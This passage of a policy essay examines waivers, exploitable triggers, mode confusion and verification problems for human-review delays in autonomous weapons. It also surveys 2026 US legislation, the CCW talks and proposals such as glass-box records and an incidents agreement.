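### Waivers that become routine

A commander who has used a waiver without an accident has a reason to ask for another. If this keeps happening, operating under a waiver becomes normal. According to Basumallik and colleagues, section 1061 of the 2026 defense act already requires the Pentagon to report any waiver of its directive on autonomous weapons within 30 days.

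Two proposals would allow waivers of a requirement for human judgment over autonomous weapons that use lethal force. One is Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*. The other is the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Tom Barrett, a sponsor of H.R. 9729, offered to the House's defense bill. Their terms show how Congress might control waivers of a review delay, although neither sets one in seconds.

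| Measure | Who can waive | Notice to Congress | How long a waiver lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1061 (law) | Deputy defense secretary, under the directive | Within 30 days | Notice must give an expected duration |
| Slotkin's bill | Defense secretary only | Within 5 days | Up to a year, renewable |
| Barrett's amendment | Defense secretary | Within 5 days | Notice must give the duration |
| ARI's proposal | Operational commanders | Required, with no deadline given | Not specified |

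Notice to Congress can come too late to matter. At the pace of the 2026 US strikes on Iran, about 340 targets a day, a campaign would hit around 1,700 targets in five days and 10,000 in 30. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has proposed requiring notice 15 days before the Pentagon deploys certain high-consequence AI systems, or up to 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section*, 2026). Advance notice would give Congress a chance to object, but a commander who suddenly needs to suspend a delay can't wait 15 days.

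Slotkin's bill also requires the secretary to certify that the system is no more likely to depart from the commander's intent than trained people doing the same job in the same conditions. This is a sensible test, but the Pentagon would first have to measure how often those people make mistakes. If it used an easy benchmark, such as the 80 percent passing mark for tank gunners' flash cards, a system that was wrong one time in five could qualify. An average error rate also does not reflect the danger that many copies of the same software will make the same mistake at once.

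An expiry date does little to limit a waiver if officials can keep renewing it. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that the Pentagon notify Congress when a waiver lasts longer than expected and give regular updates on any waiver without an end date. They warn that waivers from earlier years might otherwise be missing from the annual reports.

Reports to Congress should also measure the benefits of human review. H.R. 9729 would require a report one year after it became law, but that report would cover how far the bill's rules had "prevented or delayed" the use of force, not how many wrong engagements human review had stopped. According to Arms Control Today, the Senate committee's draft would require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and would set up a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Congress could use those records to compare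 engagements under a waiver with those without one.

The Senate's approach may return even if it fails this year. The Senate text largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Greenberg Traurig reports that Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee from January.

### Triggers an enemy can exploit

An enemy can try to imitate any circumstance that changes the delay. Suppose a ship switches to automatic fire whenever more than four targets approach within 20 seconds. An enemy with five cheap decoys can then decide when the ship stops waiting for its operator. The decoys might make the ship waste missiles before the real attack, or fire while an airliner is passing. ARI quotes a warning that a system whose behavior an enemy can predict is "susceptible to behavioral hacking."

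The captain can limit the damage by allowing automatic fire only against objects that fly like missiles and come from the direction of the raid, while everything else still needs approval. A cap on automatic shots would stop decoys from emptying the ship's magazine but could leave the ship undefended in a real attack of the same size. Keeping secret what triggers automatic fire would help until the enemy worked it out by sending a few decoys at a time and watching the response.

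An enemy can also try to make the delay longer. If nearby civilians add ten seconds to it, a rocket crew can gain that time by parking next to a market. The military may still want to wait, because the civilians are really there, but it should expect the tactic. Oktenli's scheme has a similar weakness. A weapon that aborts when no authorization arrives is safer in a city, but an enemy can stop its attack by jamming the link.

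### Mistaken modes and old settings

Three weapons-control orders and four Aegis settings make 12 combinations, and a crew may use different ones for aircraft and missiles. The officer whose order led a Patriot launcher to fire on the F-18 had lost track of one such setting. It would help if the display showed both the name of the mode and what would happen next, such as "this launcher will fire at track 12 when ready." Oktenli similarly wants to give operators a short list of outcomes: the system acts, hands over to a person, holds or aborts. Crews could also read back a mode change before it takes effect, though they might not have the few seconds this needs in a raid.

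A delay that changes with every target could confuse operators. An operator who gets 12 seconds for one target and 4 for the next can't develop a steady routine for checking them, so the screen would at least need to show a countdown.

A delay chosen for a war can also remain in place after the war ends. If a navy kept the 3.1-second delay from the earlier illustration during a later crisis, it would wait only about a fifth as long as it should. Crews may not notice, because most encounters end without an accident whatever the delay.

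A law that loosens the rules can be written to expire. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress writes detailed rules for autonomous weapons, it could have them expire after one or two years to force a review. Regular reviews would keep the rules up to date, but if Congress failed to renew them, any required delay they contained would expire too.

The weapon's software could return to the peacetime delay at the end of each watch unless an officer renewed the shorter one and recorded a reason. A reset during an attack could be disastrous, so the software would have to warn the crew first and wait until nothing was approaching. An enemy could then prevent the reset by keeping a drone in view of the ship, which is a good reason to let the captain order the reset manually.

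## Agreeing on limits and checking them

A captain who can shorten a ship's review delay from a menu can also lengthen it again before a foreign inspector comes aboard. Two governments that both want to keep their delays therefore need to check something other than the current setting, or accept a good deal of doubt about each other's delays.

### Why a delay is hard to verify

Cold War inspectors had a similar problem with missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, a signal that nobody could alter by editing a setting.

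A weapon that waits five seconds for human review can look just like one that doesn't, so Altmann and Sauer conclude that counting weapons or measuring their hardware is useless for checking autonomy. Inspectors would have to read the software. Altmann and Sauer think no state would allow that, and that even if one did, its crews could change the software back within minutes of the inspection.

States have good reasons to refuse inspections. The software that contains the delay may also contain the rules for recognizing a target and switching to automatic fire, and an inspector who learned those rules could work out how to fool the weapon. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that governments agree on which parts of a system to open, such as its code or logs, under terms that protect the rest. They also propose monitoring how much computing power militaries devote to AI. This might help limit the most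 advanced systems, but it wouldn't show whether a weapon waits for human review, because a timer needs almost no computing power.

A delay that varies with the circumstances is even harder to check, because no single number is correct. A two-second wait could be a violation, or it could be allowed under a waiver or an exemption for firing at incoming missiles. A treaty would have to define all of these cases, and a cheater could then use either exception as an excuse.

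Rivals can learn a little by watching each other's exercises. Suppose a target drone comes out from behind an island and a ship fires at it three seconds later. If the ship could not have detected the drone earlier, it did not wait five seconds for human review. If the ship fires after 12 seconds, an observer can't tell whether an operator spent five of them reviewing the target or the software spent all 12 classifying it. A navy that knows it is being watched can also fire slowly on purpose.

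States sometimes agree to bans they can't check. The Biological Weapons Convention dates from 1972 and still has no formal verification system, despite decades of negotiation. Fujimoto and Benz blame the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the peaceful uses of most of the research. They expect limits on military AI to be even harder to verify. A review delay is at least as easy to hide as military AI, though it is easier to define.

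### What inspectors could check instead

A treaty could limit what autonomous weapons may attack. In a working paper for UN talks that began on August 31, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature," such as tanks and warships. A house or a bridge becomes a military objective only because of how someone uses it.

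Investigators could check such a rule by looking at what a weapon hit and, if they recovered the wreckage, at what its software could recognize, though these checks would not reveal how long any weapon waits. The rule would keep weapons from firing on their own in cases where a short review is most dangerous, such as the man with a tube on his shoulder. It would probably also stop a warship from firing automatically at a suicide boat, since attackers usually make these by filling ordinary boats with explosives.

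A state could evade the rule by adding a new type of target in a software update just before a war. It could also claim that its drone had attacked a truck rather than the driver, or that an operator had chosen the target. Even so, states have banned a use of a technology before without banning the technology itself. A 1995 protocol bans laser weapons designed to blind people but, as Altmann and Sauer point out, still allows other military and civilian uses of lasers.

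Limits on numbers and places are easier to observe, at least for large weapons. Satellite images can show how many warships there are and roughly where they are. Counting ships doesn't reveal their review delays, but keeping them farther apart gives both sides more time regardless of their software. If the two hostile ships in the earlier illustration had to stay 20 km apart instead of 9, a missile flying at 900 meters per second would take 22 seconds to arrive instead of 10.

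Small drones are a much bigger problem, because trucks and shipping containers can hide them and aircraft can carry them to the edge of a forbidden zone. A state could also deploy remotely piloted drones within the limits and make them autonomous overnight. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement among the leading powers to keep their swarms apart and to put targets such as nuclear weapons off limits. They doubt that any state able to build such swarms would agree to give up so much military capability.

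Of these checks, only records could measure a delay directly. Altmann and Sauer propose putting a "glass box" in every relevant weapon to store all sensor and control data that passes between the weapon and its operators. If another state suspected a violation, it could ask for the records of that engagement, and the accused state would give them in encrypted form to an international monitoring body. Investigators could then see when the system recommended firing, what the operator did, and when the weapon fired.

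The accused state would control the box until then, so it could delete a record, forge one, or report that the box sank with the ship. Altmann and Sauer suggest that tamper-resistant databases such as blockchains might help. For example, a weapon could send the monitoring body a short digital fingerprint of each record as soon as it fired. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the engagement, but a record altered later would no longer match it. This would not help if the weapon had recorded false data or if jamming had blocked the transmission.

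Even a complete and accurate record would describe only one engagement. It would show that an operator had five seconds for review, but not whether the operator used them to think. Investigators would also get the record only after people had died, and perhaps not until the war was over.

A state could also demonstrate its human controls to foreign observers. During an exercise, the system would recommend firing, the operator would do nothing, and the observers would see that the weapon didn't fire. The operator would then approve a second target, and the observers would time the wait. This would show that the control exists and that at least one crew can use it.

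A demonstration on one ship would not prove that other ships use the control, or that this one does when nobody is watching. Observers could make cheating harder by choosing the ship at short notice. A sealed timer outside the AI that blocked the firing circuit for five seconds would also help, because inspectors could check the seal on their next visit. Oktenli similarly wants to enforce a weapon's permissions in hardware. A crew could still wire around the timer, but that would take longer than changing a setting and might leave marks. Navies would dislike a timer they could not switch off during a missile attack, but an emergency switch would bring back much of the original problem.

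### Restraint that depends on the rival

A state can keep its review delay without a treaty, as long as its rival appears to keep one too. This policy, called conditional restraint, gives the rival a reason not to cut its own delay, because any advantage will last only until the other side finds out and responds. It doesn't require inspectors, but each side has to be able to tell fairly quickly and accurately what the other is doing.

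Quick detection is unlikely in peacetime, because warships rarely fire at each other. A navy could remove its delay and reveal nothing for years. If its rival found out only when the first missiles of a war were fired, the threat to respond would come too late to deter anything. Detection can be difficult even in wars with many attacks to study. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) notes that public information doesn't always establish how far humans were involved in individual attacks.

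Mistakes can also end the arrangement when both sides are honest. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance its rival has secretly cut its delay. Its intelligence source reports a cut 60 percent of the time when there is one and 10 percent of the time when there isn't. In 1,000 such cases, the source would correctly report 60 of the 100 real cuts and wrongly report a cut in 90 of the other 900. So when the source reports a cut, there is a 60 percent chance (90 in 150) that the rival has not cut its delay.

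In the earlier stag hunt, a government should keep its delay only if it is at least 67 percent sure that its rival will do the same. The government would therefore cut its delay, even though the rival is probably still waiting. The rival may then detect this real cut and respond with one of its own.

A second source of the same quality, with independent errors, would change the decision.

| What the two sources report | Chance that the rival is still waiting |
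|---|---|
| Neither reports a cut | 98% |
| Only one reports a cut | 77% |
| Both report a cut | 20% |

The government should now keep its delay unless both sources report a cut. This protects an honest rival but makes a dishonest one harder to catch, since both sources detect a real cut only 36 percent of the time. The sources also have to be independent, so two agencies that rely on the same defector count as one source.

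Small error rates add up over the years. Suppose two honest governments each have a 10 percent chance per year of wrongly deciding that the other has cheated, and that either would respond by permanently cutting its own delay. The chance that both delays are still intact after ten years is only about 12 percent. If waiting for a second source lowers each government's error rate to 1 percent, the chance rises to 82 percent.

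A temporary response does less damage. If both sides dropped their delays for six months after each false alarm and then restored them, the governments with the 10 percent error rate would spend only about 9 percent of the time without delays. Review delays suit this approach because a navy can restore a delay as easily as it cut it. But a rival that expects only six months of punishment has less to fear from cheating, particularly if it thinks it can win a war in that time.

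### Where the talks stood in December 2026

None of the main international agreements and talks on military AI is known to set a minimum review time.

The longest-running talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On September 4, 2026, its expert group on autonomous weapons agreed on the elements of a possible future instrument, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarized the elements at a meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. They describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirm that the laws of war apply to it, require control and human judgment, and cover reducing risks and assigning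 responsibility. His summary did not mention any number of seconds for human review.

The wording on human control leaves states a lot of room for interpretation. An earlier draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control," which is about as flexible as the "appropriate levels" in US policy. Turkey said it doesn't read the group's references to control and human judgment as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to another United Nations transcript. Russia repeated that each state should choose its own methods of control. Under either position, a government could argue that a weapon with no review delay complies.

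The 2025 draft also shows how an exception can make a ban harder to check. It would have banned states from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully, but would have let them keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures. An inspector who found such a weapon in a warehouse could not have treated that alone as a violation.

Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in major changes at the last minute and that the final text had lost important paragraphs. It wanted the convention's review conference in November to begin negotiating a binding protocol, as did about 100 countries, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

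The conference ended early on November 21 with a compromise in which governments agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years but left open whether it would be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group may recommend a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The convention decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a deal, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

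Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want states that support a treaty to consider leaving the convention and negotiating elsewhere. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. A treaty among willing states could include stronger rules and perhaps glass boxes. But it would do little about a race to shorten delays if the countries with the fastest weapons stayed out, because a navy worried about Russian ships would have no more time for human review if Austria joined and Russia did not.

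The United States has had more success with voluntary statements. Horowitz reports that sixty countries have endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and credits it with starting to build shared norms. The declaration is not a treaty and sets no review time, so a state can endorse it without changing how long any of its weapons wait for human review.

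In November 2024, US president Joe Biden and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. This is the clearest US-Chinese understanding about human control, but it doesn't cover ships' guns or drones. It also sets no minimum time for a decision, so a leader who approved a launch after ten seconds would still comply. Horowitz sees the agreement as evidence that the two governments share an interest in avoiding accidental war.

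A newer arrangement followed the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the US announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. As announced, the arrangement provides for communication but does not limit weapons. Officials could use such a channel to explain a mistaken shot, but could hardly do so in the ten seconds a missile takes to cross 9 km. The channel is more likely to help after the first exchange of fire, when the two governments are deciding whether to continue fighting.

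### An agreement on incidents

Horowitz proposes a more specific arrangement, an "autonomous incidents agreement." He models it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set up ways to notify each other and share information so their navies would be less likely to misread each other's movements. He thinks the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly." The new agreement would encourage states to share information about autonomous systems, especially deployed ones, and could build on existing US-Chinese talks about maritime incidents.

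A navy might tell its rival that it will test automatic defenses in a certain area for two days, so the rival could keep its ships away. After an accident, the navy could explain it to the rival before the rival decided how to respond. Neither step requires the navy to reveal how long its weapons wait.

The hard part is getting the other side to believe the explanation. Horowitz notes that it is difficult to show that a software failure was an accident. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI can fail in ways its owners can't explain, and that the owners may be unable to promise the failure won't happen again. A glass-box record would help if the navy were willing to share it. If the record showed that the system had fired half a second after mistaking sun glint for a launch, the rival would have some reason to believe no officer had ordered the attack. But a state that had attacked deliberately would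 want to fake such a record, so the rival would also need some assurance that it was genuine.

Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. In a crisis, a government may not want to reveal where its autonomous systems are, and its rival may suspect that a notice about a test is cover for an attack. He also warns that openness could expose a weapon's capabilities or help an opponent make its own systems more reliable, which the US would be wary of doing for China. He thinks the easiest measures would improve safety without improving performance. He compares them to permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, but says it is unclear how an AI equivalent would work.

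These limits are serious, but the agreement requires much less of states than a delay threshold would. Two navies could adopt it even if they disagreed about how long a weapon should wait, or if neither trusted the other's claims about its software.

### Acting alone

Wesley and Poynton write in Small Wars Journal that "unilateral restraint is not arms control." This is correct as a definition, since arms control limits both sides and a state that alone keeps a review delay limits only itself. Wesley and Poynton add that international limits will matter only with verification, deterrence and consequences for cheating. A treaty on review delays would be hard to verify, which would make deterrence and consequences hard to apply.

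But a delay can be worth keeping even if it isn't arms control. A military that waits long enough to avoid shooting down its own pilots benefits whatever its rival does. In the earlier formula, the best delay stayed above two seconds even after a faster rival doubled the risk of waiting. One ship's delay can also slow an exchange of fire when the other ship shoots only in reply. Wesley and Poynton partly accept this. They call restraint that reduces harm "a moral achievement" and object to restraint that merely makes American forces slower and more vulnerable. The dispute is therefore about which kind of restraint a particular delay is, and the answer can differ between a missile defense system and a drone over a city.

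Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a broader case for acting alone in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that the United States should work on AI safety both by itself and with others, and avoid provoking a race. In their view, China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American rush could create the competition it was meant to win. A government could likewise start a race to cut review delays if it shortened its own because it wrongly believed that its rival already had. As with *The Manhattan Trap*, though, the argument is weaker for review delays because the danger is much smaller.

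Visible restraint can also make an agreement more likely by reducing distrust, as can the risky gestures that Kydd studied. A government might invite observers to an exercise, or publish the records of a mistaken engagement, without asking for anything in return.

Wesley and Poynton's objection applies most strongly to a delay that a government announces and can't suspend. A rival could time an attack to arrive before the review ended, and the government would have promised not to adapt. The government could avoid much of this risk by announcing that its weapons wait for review in peacetime, while keeping the length of the delay secret and reserving the right to shorten it in war. The rival would have less to exploit, but also less reason to be reassured, because the promise would end just when a short delay became most dangerous to it.
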